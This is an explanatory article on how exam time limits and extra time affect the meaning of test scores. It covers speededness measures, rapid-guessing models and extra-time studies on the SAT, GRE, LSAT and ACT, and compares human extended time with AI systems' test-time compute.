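# What Extra Time Does to the Meaning of a Test Score, for Students and for AI

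## Timed tests, norms and AI exam scores

Nearly all standardized exams have a time limit. Admissions officers, licensing boards and other users of the scores mostly judge a score by how other people did on the same exam under the same limit. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure knowledge and mental abilities, have examined the effects of time limits since at least the 1920s. The subject now matters for both students and AI systems, because many students with disabilities get extra time and AI developers report how their systems do on exams written for people.

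Suppose a student and an AI system get the same score on a three-hour exam, and the score puts the student, who used the full three hours, in the 90th percentile. For the student, this means that about 90 percent of a comparison group did no better. The percentile's meaning is much less clear for an AI system that worked for a different length of time. If the system took three days, it had 24 times as long as the student, and some people in the comparison group would surely have scored higher with that much time. If it took three minutes, it worked 60 times as fast as the student, which the percentile does not reflect.

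Testing experts have long had the same worry about people. In the foreword to Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020), a collection of chapters by measurement researchers, Mark Raymond asks whether two examinees with the same score have the same proficiency if one of them needed substantially more time. The broader question, for both humans and AI systems, is when a score keeps its meaning if the test taker works for a different length of time from the people in the comparison group.

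### From answers to percentiles

A raw score is usually the number of questions that a test taker answered correctly. The College Board, which runs the SAT for US college admissions, scored the 2018 paper test this way and took nothing off for wrong answers or blanks, according to *Understanding SAT Scores*. It then converted the raw score on each of the two main sections into a scaled score between 200 and 800. The conversion corrects for slight differences in difficulty between versions of the test, so a 600 on one version means about the same as a 600 on another, but it does not correct for time.

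To judge how good a scaled score is, a reader also needs a norm, the distribution of scores in a reference group called the norm group. A percentile gives a person's place in that distribution. College Board's *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles* defines it as the percentage of students with scores equal to or lower than the student's own, and uses two norm groups. One comes from a research study of US students in 11th and 12th grade, weighted to represent all students in those grades, including those who wouldn't normally take the SAT. The other consists of students who took the SAT and graduated in the past three school years. The same scaled score can therefore have a different percentile in each group.

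Other tests use the same idea with different numbers. Standardised scores on most educational tests run from 70 to 140, usually with an average of 100, and compare a pupil with a large national sample who took the test before its publication, according to *Making sense of scores generated by assessment*, a guide from the English research foundation NFER. In each case the norm group took the test under whatever conditions the test makers set. Under the US professional standards for testing, quoted in the lecture slides *Norms and Standardized Scores*, norms should describe their population clearly and cover the people with whom users would ordinarily want to compare their own examinees.

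Someone can score an AI system's answers by the same steps, counting the correct ones, looking up the scaled score and reading off the percentile. These steps don't show whether it makes sense to compare the system with human test takers.

### Power, speed and the reasons for a limit

Whether it makes sense depends partly on what the exam is for. Psychometricians use the term "construct" for the ability or knowledge a test is meant to measure, such as proficiency in US history or nursing. Scores also differ between people for reasons unrelated to the construct, and these differences are called construct-irrelevant variance. Michael Kane, a validity theorist at the Educational Testing Service, gives an example in Margolis and Feinberg. Some people taking an algebra test spend far longer on word problems than on equally hard problems with little text. They also skip word problems and leave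 questions at the end blank. They probably read slowly, in which case their algebra scores partly measure their reading.

In that example the harm comes from the time limit, and how much harm a time limit can do depends on the kind of test. Harold Gulliksen drew the classic distinction between speed tests and power tests in 1950. On a pure speed test the questions are, in Gulliksen's words, "so easy that the subjects never give the wrong answer", so the score shows only how many a person answers in the time allowed. A power test ideally has no time limit. In its pure form, everyone attempts every question, the questions vary in difficulty, and the score depends only on how many answers are right.

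The opening puzzle is fairly easy at these two extremes. With three days for a pure speed test, anyone would get a perfect score, so the score would carry no information. On a pure power test, the norm group also had as long as they wanted, so the extra time is no reason to doubt the comparison, though there may be other reasons. But both kinds are theoretical ideals, as Stephen Sireci and Sandra Botha point out in their chapter of Margolis and Feinberg, and most real exams have something of each. The questions get harder, as on a power test, but time is limited. Kane treats the distinction as a continuum and notes that time is rarely irrelevant, even when a test isn't meant to measure speed. If a student takes two hours to solve a quadratic equation, one might suspect that the student is not using algebra. On some exams, such as a simulated aircraft landing, speed should count.

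Exams that are supposed to measure knowledge have time limits mostly for practical reasons. Someone has to pay for the room and the proctors, and when a commercial center gives the test, every extra hour of "seat time" can raise the cost to examinees. Examinees also get tired. Raymond mentions a US licensing exam for physicians that already takes a full day, so its makers could not simply add hours. The alternative is to cut questions, but a shorter exam covers less of the subject and gives less reliable scores, meaning scores that would vary more if the same person took the exam again.

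The main measurement reason for a common time limit is that it puts everyone in the same conditions, which makes their results easier to compare. Daniel Jurich, in the history that opens Margolis and Feinberg, traces the practice back at least to the Chinese civil service examinations of the 15th century, where candidates had one night and one day to finish their poems and essays. The US Army began giving recruits timed tests in 1917. Tests sometimes have no limit where comparison matters less. Many US states, for example, set none on their school achievement tests because they want to find out what students can do, not how quickly they can do it.

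### What a score is evidence for

Psychometricians now mostly judge the validity of a particular interpretation or use of a score, rather than of the exam itself. The same mathematics score may be good evidence that a student has learned the syllabus but poor evidence that the student will make a good engineer.

Kane tests an interpretation by laying it out as a chain, or network, of inferences that leads from the performance to a claim about the test taker, and from the claim to a use. For an admissions exam, the chain might begin with a scoring rule that turns a student's answers into a score. An admissions officer infers from the score that the student would do about as well on similar questions on another day. The officer then infers something about the construct, for instance that the student reasons well with numbers, or reasons better than most applicants, and concludes from this that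 the student can cope with the course. Every step rests on assumptions, and strong steps don't make up for a weak one, so validation means looking for the weak steps. Kane quotes Lee Cronbach, an earlier theorist, who thought that validators should try "to find out what might be wrong" with an interpretation rather than set out to defend it.

A time limit can affect this chain at several points. Kane defines "time-limit error" as the difference between the score a person would get with unlimited time and the score they get under the limit. On a power test, this is an error in the full sense, because the test is not meant to measure speed. Its consequences depend on whose scores it affects and what claim is being made from them.

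In the simplest case, the time limit lowers everyone's score by exactly four points. Under a criterion-referenced reading, which compares a score with a fixed standard such as a pass mark, some people who know enough to pass will fail. A norm-referenced reading, which compares a score with other people's scores, is unaffected because the differences between people stay the same. Kane notes, however, that the error cancels only if the time limits are the same. Someone who works without the limit scores four points too high relative to everyone else, so a percentile depends on equal time in a way that a count of correct answers does not.

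In practice, a time limit lowers some people's scores more than others'. If it lowers one group's scores more on an exam where speed is irrelevant, the exam is biased against that group. When the same individuals lose more points every time they take the test, their slowness becomes a stable part of their scores. The usual statistics then tend to make the test look more reliable, although part of what it consistently measures is speed.

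Independent errors combine by their squares, so a small error adds little to a larger one. An error of 5 points and another of 1 point give a total of √(5² + 1²), or about 5.1 points, which is only 2 percent more than the larger error alone. Kane therefore suggests that time-limit errors hardly affect overall precision as long as they stay below roughly a fifth to a third of the size of all the other errors combined. Kane does not apply this rule to differences between groups, where even a small bias raises ethical and legal problems.

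AI researchers have begun to make the same kind of argument about their own tests. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference rather than a direct measurement, and that anyone who treats it as evidence of capability already assumes some theory of what being capable means. In their account, most AI evaluations implicitly rely on the oldest theory in psychometrics, in which a score is a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. This assumption is fairly reasonable for people. Jo and Wilson think that current AI systems violate it systematically, since the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context can all push a model's score in a consistent direction. They write the score as a true score plus a separate term for each of these influences, plus random error, and they leave the list of terms open. The amount of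 computation the system uses is an obvious candidate for another term.

### Extra time for people

The people who most often work outside the standard limit are those with an extended-time accommodation, which is extra testing time for a disability. They usually get 25, 50 or 100 percent more time, so a three-hour exam becomes 3.75, 4.5 or 6 hours long. Benjamin Lovett, who reviews the practice in Margolis and Feinberg, calls it the most common accommodation on virtually every test. Many of those who receive it have no sensory or physical disability. On admission, certification and licensing tests, agencies most commonly make accommodations for learning disabilities and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and many report more requests from people with anxiety and other psychiatric conditions. Some examinees need extra time because another accommodation slows them down, such as having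 a person read the questions aloud.

Extra time is now very common in England. *Access arrangements for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025), from the exams regulator Ofqual, covers the main school exams, which most students take between 16 and 18. Exam boards approved 25 percent extra time for between 16.6 and 25.5 percent of students who took these exams in 2024 to 2025, compared with 14.7 to 20.6 percent the year before. Longer extensions were rare, at 0.3 to 0.4 percent. The ranges are wide because Ofqual cannot match every approval to a student who sat exams that year, and it expects the upper figure for the latest year to come down. The figures count approvals, not how many students used the time. The share was 22.4 to 32.1 percent in independent schools and 14.6 to 22.0 percent in state-funded secondary schools. This gap has since widened, according to newer Ofqual data reported in Tes' *The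 growing gap between private and state students on exam time* (2026). With shares this large, a norm based on everyone who sat the exam could already mix results from two different time limits.

The case for extended time rests on the idea of construct-irrelevant variance. If a disability slows a person down, and the test isn't meant to measure speed, then the standard limit makes the score too low and extra time makes it more accurate. Nobody can estimate precisely how much time a particular person needs on a particular test, which is one reason extensions come in round numbers. An extension that is too short leaves part of the disadvantage in place, and Kane warns that one that is too long may give the person an advantage over everybody else. Lovett takes up two questions that S. E. Phillips proposed in 1994 for any accommodation: whether it changes the skill that the test measures, and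 whether scores with it have a different meaning from scores without it. Both questions apply equally to an AI system that ran for three days, but the system has no disability for the extra time to offset.

### How a language model takes an exam

The AI systems that developers most often test on written exams are language models, which read and write text in tokens, each a short word or part of a word. A model writes its reply one token at a time, doing a new round of calculation for each one based on the question and the reply so far. Early language models usually gave an answer immediately. Many current ones first write out long reasoning, in which they can try a method, check it, drop it and try another, before giving the answer that is scored.

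Test-time compute is all the computation a system uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Longer reasoning uses more of it, and so does having the model attempt the same question many times and then choosing among the answers. Those attempts can run in parallel. A reasoning budget is a setting or cap on how much test-time compute the model may use on a question, often a maximum number of tokens. The developer or user may set it low for a quick reply or very high for a hard exam.

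None of this determines how long the exam takes. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 9,000 tokens in three minutes, 540,000 in three hours and about 13 million in three days. Hardware ten times as fast would produce the same 540,000 tokens in 18 minutes, and the answers could be identical. Jo and Wilson note that an AI system's response time often depends mainly on hardware, on how many requests the machine handles together and on the network, none of which has much to do with ability. A three-hour limit restricts how much thinking a human examinee can do, but the amount of computation a language model can do in that time also depends on how fast it runs. An exam report that gives only the hours therefore leaves out how much computation went into the answers.

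## How psychometricians tell whether a time limit changes scores

Working longer than the norm group matters most if that group ran short of time. If nearly everyone in it had as much time as they could use, the norm would be much the same without the limit. Psychometricians call the limit's influence on scores "speededness." The 2014 edition of the US *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, quoted by Daniel Jurich in Margolis and Feinberg, defines it as the extent to which scores depend on "the rate at which work is performed" as well as on correct answers. Researchers have tried to measure speededness for about a century, and the simplest measures fail on most modern exams.

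### Lower scores and changed rankings

A time limit can lower scores, meaning that people would get more questions right if they had longer. It can also change the ranking, so that a person who comes tenth under the limit would come fifth without it. Scores can fall without the ranking changing, as when everyone loses exactly four points.

Early testers cared mainly about how a test ranked people, and many thought that time limits hardly affected the ranking. Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who proposed that all mental abilities share a single general factor, believed that this factor appears in both the speed and the quality of thinking. *Factors of Level and Speed of Intelligence* (Nummenmaa, 1960) quotes his opinion that it is "a most grave error" to think that some people reason clearly but slowly. If Spearman was right, a strict limit and a generous one would put people in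 the same order, and test makers could choose whichever was convenient.

An experiment published by Ruch and Koerth in 1923 seemed to support this. They gave 122 people the Army Alpha, the test the US Army had used on recruits in the First World War. Each person wrote in black pencil for the standard time, in blue for the same length of time again, and in red for as long as they liked, adding or changing answers at each stage. The researchers used the colors to work out each person's score at the end of each stage. According to Jurich, scores at the standard time correlated at 0.966 with scores after double time and at 0.945 with untimed scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

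In 1945 Davidson and Carroll explained why these correlations between timed and untimed scores come out too high. A person's untimed score includes the answers given within the time limit, in black pencil, so the researchers were partly correlating the timed score with itself. Suppose timed scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the points people gain afterwards have a standard deviation of 3 and are uncorrelated with the timed scores. The timed and untimed totals still correlate at 10/√(10² + 3²), or about 0.96. Lucky guesses and slips from the first stage also carry over into the later totals. And if the standard limit already lets most people finish, the two totals are nearly equal for most people, whatever the relation between speed and ability.

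Davidson and Carroll then ran their own study with parts of a revised Army Alpha and several other tests. They recorded each person's timed score, untimed score and time to finish, and applied factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying variables that could explain the correlations among many measurements. The untimed scores reflected one factor, which they interpreted as power, and the finishing times reflected a second, uncorrelated factor, which they interpreted as speed. The timed scores reflected both, and the time limit determines how much each one counts. Nummenmaa points out that someone predicting a later outcome could measure speed and power separately and choose the weights that predict it best, and that the weights set by a time limit can at most predict it equally well.

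A high correlation between timed and untimed scores can also hide the people whom the limit hurts most. In 1950 William Mollenkopf tested whether the SAT's time limits handicapped slow but able students, using specially written verbal and mathematics tests. High-school students worked in red pencil until time ran out and then finished in blue. *An Annotated Bibliography of Studies of Test Speededness* (Donlon, 1980) reports that timed and untimed scores correlated at 0.94 and 0.91 on the two verbal tests and at 0.81 and 0.82 on the two mathematics tests. When Mollenkopf plotted the individual scores, he found that the limit had clearly hurt a small but noticeable group. The design had the flaw that Davidson and Carroll described, so the true agreement in mathematics was probably even lower.

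Lee Cronbach and W. G. Warrington found a way around that flaw in 1951. They called a test completely unspeeded if more time would change nobody's standing, and they proposed a coefficient, tau (τ), for how far a test departs from this. The same people take two equivalent versions of the test, A and B, each once with the time limit (t) and once without it (p, for power):

τ = 1 − [r(At, Bp) × r(Ap, Bt)] / [r(At, Bt) × r(Ap, Bp)]

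Each r is a correlation. The two in the numerator compare a timed score on one version with an untimed score on the other, so the scores have no answers in common. Even if the time limit had no effect, these correlations would be below 1 because every score contains some random error. The two in the denominator compare the versions under the same conditions, so they estimate reliability. Dividing by them corrects for the error, making the fraction the squared correlation that timed and untimed scores would have without it. When people keep their relative positions, the fraction is 1 and tau is 0.

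Suppose both correlations in the numerator are 0.72 and the reliabilities are 0.85 with the limit and 0.90 without it. The fraction is 0.518/0.765, or about 0.68, so tau is about 0.32. This means the timed scores do not account for roughly a third of the reliable variation in what people can do with unlimited time.

Tau measures only changes in relative position, so it is 0 if every person would gain four points from more time. A low tau supports comparisons among people who share a time limit, but it doesn't justify comparing a six-hour score with a three-hour norm. Researchers could also calculate tau for a group of AI models, using a low and a high reasoning budget in place of the two time conditions. With people, the procedure was expensive and awkward because everyone had to sit the exam several times, and test makers rarely used it.

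### Counting the questions people did not reach

Test makers wanted a number that they could get from one ordinary sitting. On paper tests, the only visible trace of the limit was the run of blank answers at the end, so the indices of the 1950s to 1970s mostly relied on these. Take four people who have just sat a 40-question test:

| Person | Right | Wrong | Not reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 10 | 0 |
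| Ben | 28 | 8 | 4 |
| Cleo | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| Dan | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Harold Gulliksen, who drew the distinction between speed and power tests, used W for the number of wrong answers, U for the number of unreached questions, and E = W + U for the number of points lost. Later, in 1971, Richard Stafford introduced the simplest index, the speededness quotient, which is the sum of U over all test takers divided by the sum of E. The four people lost 58 points, 20 of them on questions they did not reach. Their quotient is 20/58, or 0.34, which means about a third of the lost points were due to the time limit.

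Gulliksen was more interested in differences between people. His 1950 index is S_U/S_E, the standard deviation of U divided by that of E. The ratio is 0 on a pure power test, where U is zero for everyone, and 1 on a pure speed test, where E equals U. Gulliksen suggested treating a test as mainly a power test if the ratio was below 0.10. For the four people, the ratio is 3.32/3.84, or about 0.86, so their differences in points lost come mostly from how far they got in the test.

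Between the two extremes Gulliksen's ratio is hard to interpret. The variance of E has three parts:

S_E² = S_W² + S_U² + 2 r S_W S_U

where r is the correlation between W and U. If slower people make fewer mistakes, r is negative, the last term cancels some of the variance, and the ratio can exceed 1. Gulliksen suggested looking at S_W/S_E as well, which shows how much wrong answers contribute. But when S_U/S_E is 0.75, the second ratio can be anything from 0.25 to 1.75, depending on r, and the two can point to opposite conclusions.

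Practitioners preferred a rule of thumb that Frances Swineford set out in a 1956 manual for the Educational Testing Service. Under this rule, a test is unspeeded if every test taker reaches at least 75 percent of the questions and at least 80 percent of test takers reach the last one. The test in the example meets the first condition because all four people reached at least 32 of the 40 questions, but it fails the second because only Ana, 25 percent of the group, reached the last question.

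Well-known exams have failed it too. In *Relevant and Irrelevant Speededness*, Powers and Swinton (1976) analyzed three sections of the GRE, a US admissions test for graduate study. In the verbal reasoning section, 46.9 percent of candidates attempted the last question, compared with 70.9 percent in passage comprehension and only 23.8 percent in the quantitative section.

Swineford admitted that the cutoffs were arbitrary, but they remained in use, probably because anyone could apply them by counting. *Methods for Measuring Speededness* (Cintron, 2021) reviews more than half a century of research on better methods and notes that testing programs still use such rules. The 2014 *Standards* also tell test developers to check, at a minimum, how many people complete the test and how many leave particular questions blank.

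### Guessing hides the time limit

Now suppose the same four people fill in their blanks at random in the last minute. Each question has four options, so on average they get a quarter of the guesses right. Ben's score rises from 28 to 29, Cleo's from 24 to 26, and Dan's from 20 to 22. Because nobody has an unreached question any more, Stafford's quotient falls from 0.34 to 0, Gulliksen's ratio falls from 0.86 to 0, and the test meets both of Swineford's conditions. By all three measures the test is now unspeeded, although the time limit hasn't changed.

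The time limit still distorts the scores a lot. Cleo got 24 of the first 32 questions right, or 75 percent, and at that rate would have scored 30 with enough time to finish all 40. Guessing on the last eight recovers only two of the six points she lost. Ben, who got 28 of 36 right, would probably have scored about 31 with enough time and beaten Ana.

In 1979, Susan Rindler objected that the indices from a single sitting all assume that people give full consideration to every question they answer, that they leave questions blank in the middle of a test for reasons other than time, and that the blanks at the end are exactly the questions they had no time for. As Jurich remarks, people would have to ignore the clock and follow a strategy that lowers their own scores. Many instead skip a hard question, intending to come back, and then run out of time, so the time limit can cause blanks in the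 middle too. Rindler concluded that the indices gave no information about how time affected scores.

How much people guess depends on the scoring. Some tests once used formula scoring, which deducts a fraction of a point for each wrong answer, so blind guesses gain nothing on average and leaving a blank is reasonable. Bejar (1985), in *Test Speededness Under Number-Right Scoring*, noted that the traditional procedures assume formula scoring and looked for another method for tests that simply count correct answers, such as the Test of English as a Foreign Language. On an exam like the 2018 SAT, which took nothing off for wrong answers, a sensible candidate leaves no blanks. A high completion rate on such an exam is therefore poor evidence that the norm group had enough time. Tau does not have this problem, because it depends on what people do when they get more time.

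Even without extra time, guesses leave some trace in the answers. A random guess on a four-option question is wrong three times out of four, so correct answers become rarer toward the end among people who ran out of time. *Does Rapid Guessing Prevent the Detection of the Effect of a Time Limit* (Schweizer, Krampen and French, 2021) used simulated data to test whether factor analysis could detect this pattern. The model has one factor for the ability and another for processing speed, whose influence begins late in the test and grows along an S-shaped curve. Guessing multiplies that influence by (f − 1)/f, where f is the number of options, so three-quarters of it remains with four options and half with two. The method detected the effect of the time limit despite the guessing, though detection may depend on the number of options. It can show that a limit affected a group's answers, but not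 which of one person's answers were guesses.

The same drop in accuracy also makes questions near the end of a speeded test look harder than they are. If developers later move one of these questions to the beginning of a new version, it will be easier than they estimated, and this error can distort the conversion that makes scores on different versions comparable.

### Finding rapid guesses in response times

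Computer-based testing gave researchers a record of how long each person spends on each question. In 1995, Deborah Schnipke used these records to study 7,218 people who took two analytical sections of the GRE. On many questions, particularly late ones, a cluster of answers came too fast for anyone to have considered the question. Schnipke called this rapid guessing, as opposed to solution behavior, and put the boundary between them at the response time where their distributions crossed. The rapid answers were right about as often as chance would predict. On a few questions, they made up as many as 20 percent of all answers. Some candidates also guessed rapidly on earlier questions, apparently to save time for later ones. Yet about 97 percent or more of the candidates had reached three-quarters of the questions in each section, and by Swineford's guidelines the test looked essentially unspeeded.

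Schnipke and David Scrams turned the idea into a statistical model in 1997. They treated the response times on each question as a mixture of two distributions:

f(t) = λ × f_guess(t) + (1 − λ) × f_solve(t)

where λ is the share of rapid guesses. The computer estimates λ and the shape of both distributions from the data, and a λ that rises toward the end of the test is a sign of time pressure. Their models use only response times, as *A heteroscedastic hidden Markov mixture model for responses and categorized response times* explains, and have no variable for a person's general speed. Later researchers added the answers. In the version in *Bayesian Analysis of Aberrant Response and Response Time Data*, the chance of a correct answer depends on ability when a person tries to solve the question, but is the same for everyone who guesses rapidly.

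Most testing programs set a simple time threshold and count any faster answer as a rapid guess. Some mistakes are unavoidable because the times for rapid guesses and considered answers overlap. Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, compared five ways of setting the threshold in 4,680 simulated conditions. In some of these conditions, the median rapid guess takes about 0.67 seconds and the median considered answer about 1.8 seconds, with a wide spread around both. A threshold of one second would miss about 39 percent of the rapid guesses and wrongly flag about 12 percent of the considered answers. The most robust of the five methods fits a mixture of two distributions, much as Schnipke and Scrams did. In an earlier experiment that checked various methods against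 people's measured reaction times, error rates ranged from 8.0 to 16.4 percent.

Even a correctly identified rapid guess may not be caused by the time limit. Holopainen and colleagues list two other causes. Some people don't care about the result, which is common when a test has no consequences for them, and some see at a glance that they can't answer the question. So rapid guesses are better evidence of speededness when they cluster at the end of an exam that matters to the candidates. *A Latent Variable Model with Change-Points and Its Application to Time Pressure* (2024) uses this pattern and models how a person's behavior shifts partway through a test.

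None of these methods detects people who hurry without guessing. Someone running late may read each question once instead of twice, answer a little less accurately, and never come near the threshold. A randomized experiment on a US medical licensing exam later suggested that many candidates pace themselves like this from early on. Bontempo (2000), in *Assessing Speededness Using Probabilistic Models*, argued that researchers should separate the effect of the limit on people's speed from the effect of that speed on their performance. A limit could make people hurry without lowering their scores. On the US licensing exam for registered nurses, Bontempo found that candidates worked faster under timed conditions and, unexpectedly, did better, although those who sped up too much did worse.

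### Modeling each person's speed

To study hurrying of this kind, researchers need an estimate of each person's speed. Several studies in the 1930s and 1940s had suggested that pace is a fairly stable personal trait. In 1948 Merle Tate found that students who were quick on easy questions also tended to be quick on hard ones, and two years later reported that response times roughly follow a normal distribution if one takes their logarithms, as Donlon summarizes. Wim van der Linden's log-normal model of 2006 rests on the same two ideas. In simplified form:

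ln T = b − s + random variation

Here T is the time a person spends on a question, b is the question's time intensity (how much time it demands), and s is the person's speed. Another parameter for each question sets the size of the random variation. Time intensity is separate from difficulty, since a question can be easy but long.

Suppose a question takes a person of average speed 60 seconds. In the simulations of Holopainen and colleagues, the standard deviation of s is about 0.22, so a person one standard deviation slower than average takes 60 × e^0.22, or about 75 seconds, and a person one standard deviation faster takes about 48. Forty such questions would take the average person 40 minutes and the slower person about 50. With a 45-minute limit, the average person finishes with five minutes left, while the slower person has to rush or leave about four questions unanswered.

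Van der Linden therefore described speededness as the probability that a person working at a given pace runs out of time. By this definition, the same exam can be unspeeded for one person and badly speeded for another, a difference that a single index for the whole exam can't show. If test makers know the time intensity of their questions and the usual spread of speeds, they can predict the effect of a proposed limit before anyone takes the exam, and they can assemble versions that take equal time. Researchers have since adapted the model to AI systems, for which "speed" must be interpreted differently.

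In its basic form, the model assumes that each person works at one speed throughout the test, so it does not fit someone who works calmly for an hour and then races through the last ten questions. Large departures from the predicted times can reveal such a person. Steady hurrying is harder to detect because the times come from people working under the limit, and someone who rushed evenly from the first question to the last looks the same in the data as someone who is naturally fast. Response times alone also do not show whether rushing lowered the person's score.

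Researchers therefore increasingly model times and answers together. For example, *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) applies a joint model to 12 questions from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds. Two questions with nearly the same rate of correct answers can take very different amounts of time, so they are equivalent only when there is no time limit. Two students can also have the same predicted distribution of response times on a question, so a short time doesn't help identify which of them answered.

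Joint models still face the problem that people can choose how to trade speed for accuracy. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off When Dealing With Not Reached Items* describes what a score usually measures as "effective ability", or how well a person performs at the speed they chose. As a person slows down, effective ability rises and eventually levels off. One sitting gives a single point on this curve. Two people with the same score and the same response times may be at different places on their curves, so that another hour would help one of them a great deal and the other not at all. Testers have to give both people the extra time to find out which one would benefit.

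## What happens when every test taker gets more time

Researchers have given extra time to large groups of ordinary test takers on several well-known exams. The average gains were mostly small, and some people gained nothing or did worse. How much a person gains depends on the questions, the scoring rule and the person's level. On some exams, scores stop improving well before people stop using the extra time.

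### Cutting questions instead of adding minutes

The obvious experiment is to give a random half of the candidates three hours and the other half four and a half. This is awkward on a real exam because everyone in a room normally starts and stops together. Researchers can run a separate trial with volunteers, but Holmes (2025), in *Time limits and speed of working in assessments*, points out that volunteers have little at stake and may not try their best. If they don't, the trial shows little about what candidates would do with more time when the result matters.

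Some US exams include an unscored section for trying out new questions. Candidates don't know which section it is, so they have a reason to try hard on it. Researchers can give some candidates more time per question by removing questions while keeping the section at 30 minutes, so that everyone still finishes together. A candidate with 23 questions instead of 35 has 78 seconds for each rather than 51, or about time and a half. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers score only the questions that all versions share.

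Cutting questions differs slightly from lengthening an exam, because someone who spends six hours on a three-hour exam may tire, while someone with fewer questions sits no longer than anyone else. The increases in time per question are also usually no more than about 50 percent, far less than the 24-fold difference between a three-hour exam and an AI system's three days.

Exams in England rarely have unscored sections, so researchers there mostly rely on blank answers. *Exploring speededness in pre-reform GCSEs* (Walland, 2024) measured the marks students lost on unanswered questions at the end of 340 past papers for GCSEs, the exams students in England take at 16. *An exploration of the effect of speededness in a selection of GCSE examinations* (He and El Masri, 2025) used a similar method. Holmes describes the evidence from the two studies as mixed. Ofqual found "substantial variation"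 between subjects in how quickly pupils finish but no evidence that speededness is a significant problem, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual calls for exam time scrutiny as revised access arrangements published* (2025). Blanks are probably more informative on written papers than on multiple-choice ones, since a candidate can't fill in an essay at random. But they don't identify candidates who finish by writing shorter and worse answers.

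### Who gained on the SAT

The largest of these experiments took place during real SAT sittings in the fall of 2000. Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley (2003), in *Effect of Fewer Questions Per Section on SAT I Scores*, gave students 30 minutes to answer either 35, 27 or 23 verbal questions or 25, 20 or 17 math questions. The shorter versions allowed roughly one and a quarter and one and a half times the standard time per question. More than 8,000 students took each version. The hardest questions came near the end of a section, so the researchers removed questions from various positions to avoid making the shorter versions easier. Some of the results surprised them, and they repeated the experiment with new questions a year later.

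Brent Bridgeman reports in a chapter of Margolis and Feinberg that the extra time raised SAT verbal scores by less than 7 points on the 200-to-800 scale. SAT scores go up in steps of 10, so the gain was less than one step.

In math, the gain depended on the type of question. On the form made up mainly of quantitative comparisons, in which students judge which of two quantities is larger, the effect was again under 7 points. On the form with ordinary multiple-choice problems, moderately high-scoring students gained about 30 points in the first experiment and 20 in the second. *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT*, in Science News, reports that the statistician Howard Wainer and colleagues analyzed data on about 100,000 SAT takers. They estimated gains of almost 35 points in math for high scorers and found no significant trend in verbal scores. *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?*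 (Bridgeman, 2012) puts the average student's math gain at about 20 points, or roughly two more correct answers on a 60-question test.

Students who scored 400 or below did not benefit, and on two of the four math sections the extra time lowered their scores. Bridgeman attributes this to formula scoring, which the SAT still used at the time and which scored a wrong answer lower than a blank. Under the standard limit, weak students often ran out of time before the hardest questions and left them blank. With more time, they tried these questions and chose attractive wrong options.

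Suppose a test deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, the usual deduction when there are five options. A student who tries eight hard questions and gets one right gains 1 point and loses 1.75, so the extra work lowers the raw score by 0.75. Blind guessing breaks even on average, but plausible wrong options can make a weak student do worse than chance. Without the deduction, trying the eight questions could not have lowered the student's score.

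The stronger students may have gained more because extra minutes help someone who knows a method and needs time to carry it out, but do little for someone who has no method. In *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance*, Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues (2005) allowed up to double time on SAT sections for a sample that included students with disabilities. They also found some benefit for middle- and high-attaining students and almost none for low-attaining students.

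The SAT experiments also showed where in a section people had been losing points. On the ninth of the 23 verbal questions that all versions of one form shared, the proportion correct rose from 0.64 to 0.70 with more time. On the twelfth of 17 shared math questions, it rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Some of these gains were larger than those near the end, so students must have been hurrying long before time ran out. An index based only on the last few questions would miss much of this effect.

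Bridgeman and colleagues also compared the scores with students' grades in high school math courses. The correlations were essentially the same with and without extra time, although less time pressure might have been expected to strengthen them, since the SAT was not supposed to measure speed. Bridgeman suggests that any gain may have been offset because extra time also lets students work backward from the answer options, which makes the test a poorer measure of mathematical reasoning.

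### The GRE, the LSAT and the ACT

On the GRE, the gains were about as small as on the SAT's verbal sections. In *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores*, Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline (2003) gave volunteers who had taken the regular exam an extra verbal or quantitative section, with either the standard time or time and a half. Among 15,948 people, the extra time added about 7 points on each scale, which also ran from 200 to 800.

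In the GRE's quantitative section, people of lower ability gained slightly more, the reverse of the SAT pattern. The GRE was by then an adaptive test, on which the computer picks each question's difficulty based on the answers so far. This may explain the difference, because an adaptive test gives weaker candidates questions they have some chance of solving, rather than a run of very hard ones at the end.

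Earlier experimenters mainly wanted to know whether time limits put Black students or women at a disadvantage. In 1972 Evans and Reilly tested this on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They gave some candidates 35 reading questions in 40 minutes and others 27 questions in the same time, which allowed about 30 percent more time per question. At regular test centers, where about 5,000 people took each version, the extra time raised scores by about 22 points on a scale with a standard deviation of about 100. At special centers that served mainly Black colleges and charged no fee, the gain was about 33 points.

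Evans and Reilly concluded that both groups benefited equally. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because only 230 and 235 people took the two versions at the special centers, which gives the 33-point estimate a standard error of about 9 points. Chance could easily account for the 11-point difference between the centers, but the data are also compatible with a true difference more than twice as large. However, students at the special centers guessed less as time ran out, which made their gain look slightly bigger than it was.

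Later studies with more people support the same conclusion. In December 1976, Wild and Durso gave an experimental GRE section at about 550 test centers, allowing 20 minutes at roughly half of them and 30 at the rest. *Effect of Increased Test-Taking Time on Test Scores* (1979) reports that scores were higher with 30 minutes, by about the same amount for men and women and for Black and white candidates. Bridgeman and colleagues found no significant differences of this kind on the SAT either.

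A 2016 study of a computer version of the ACT found larger effects. Li, Yi and Harris gave the test under three timing conditions. On one question near the end of the reading section, the share of students who answered correctly rose from 50 percent with standard time to about 65 percent with more. With ten extra minutes, the share who left three or more questions blank fell from 36 to 18 percent in reading and from 27 to 5 percent in science. Bridgeman notes that these results are hard to interpret because nothing depended on the scores. The ACT doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, so students who cared about the result would have left no blanks.

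### When running out of time costs much more

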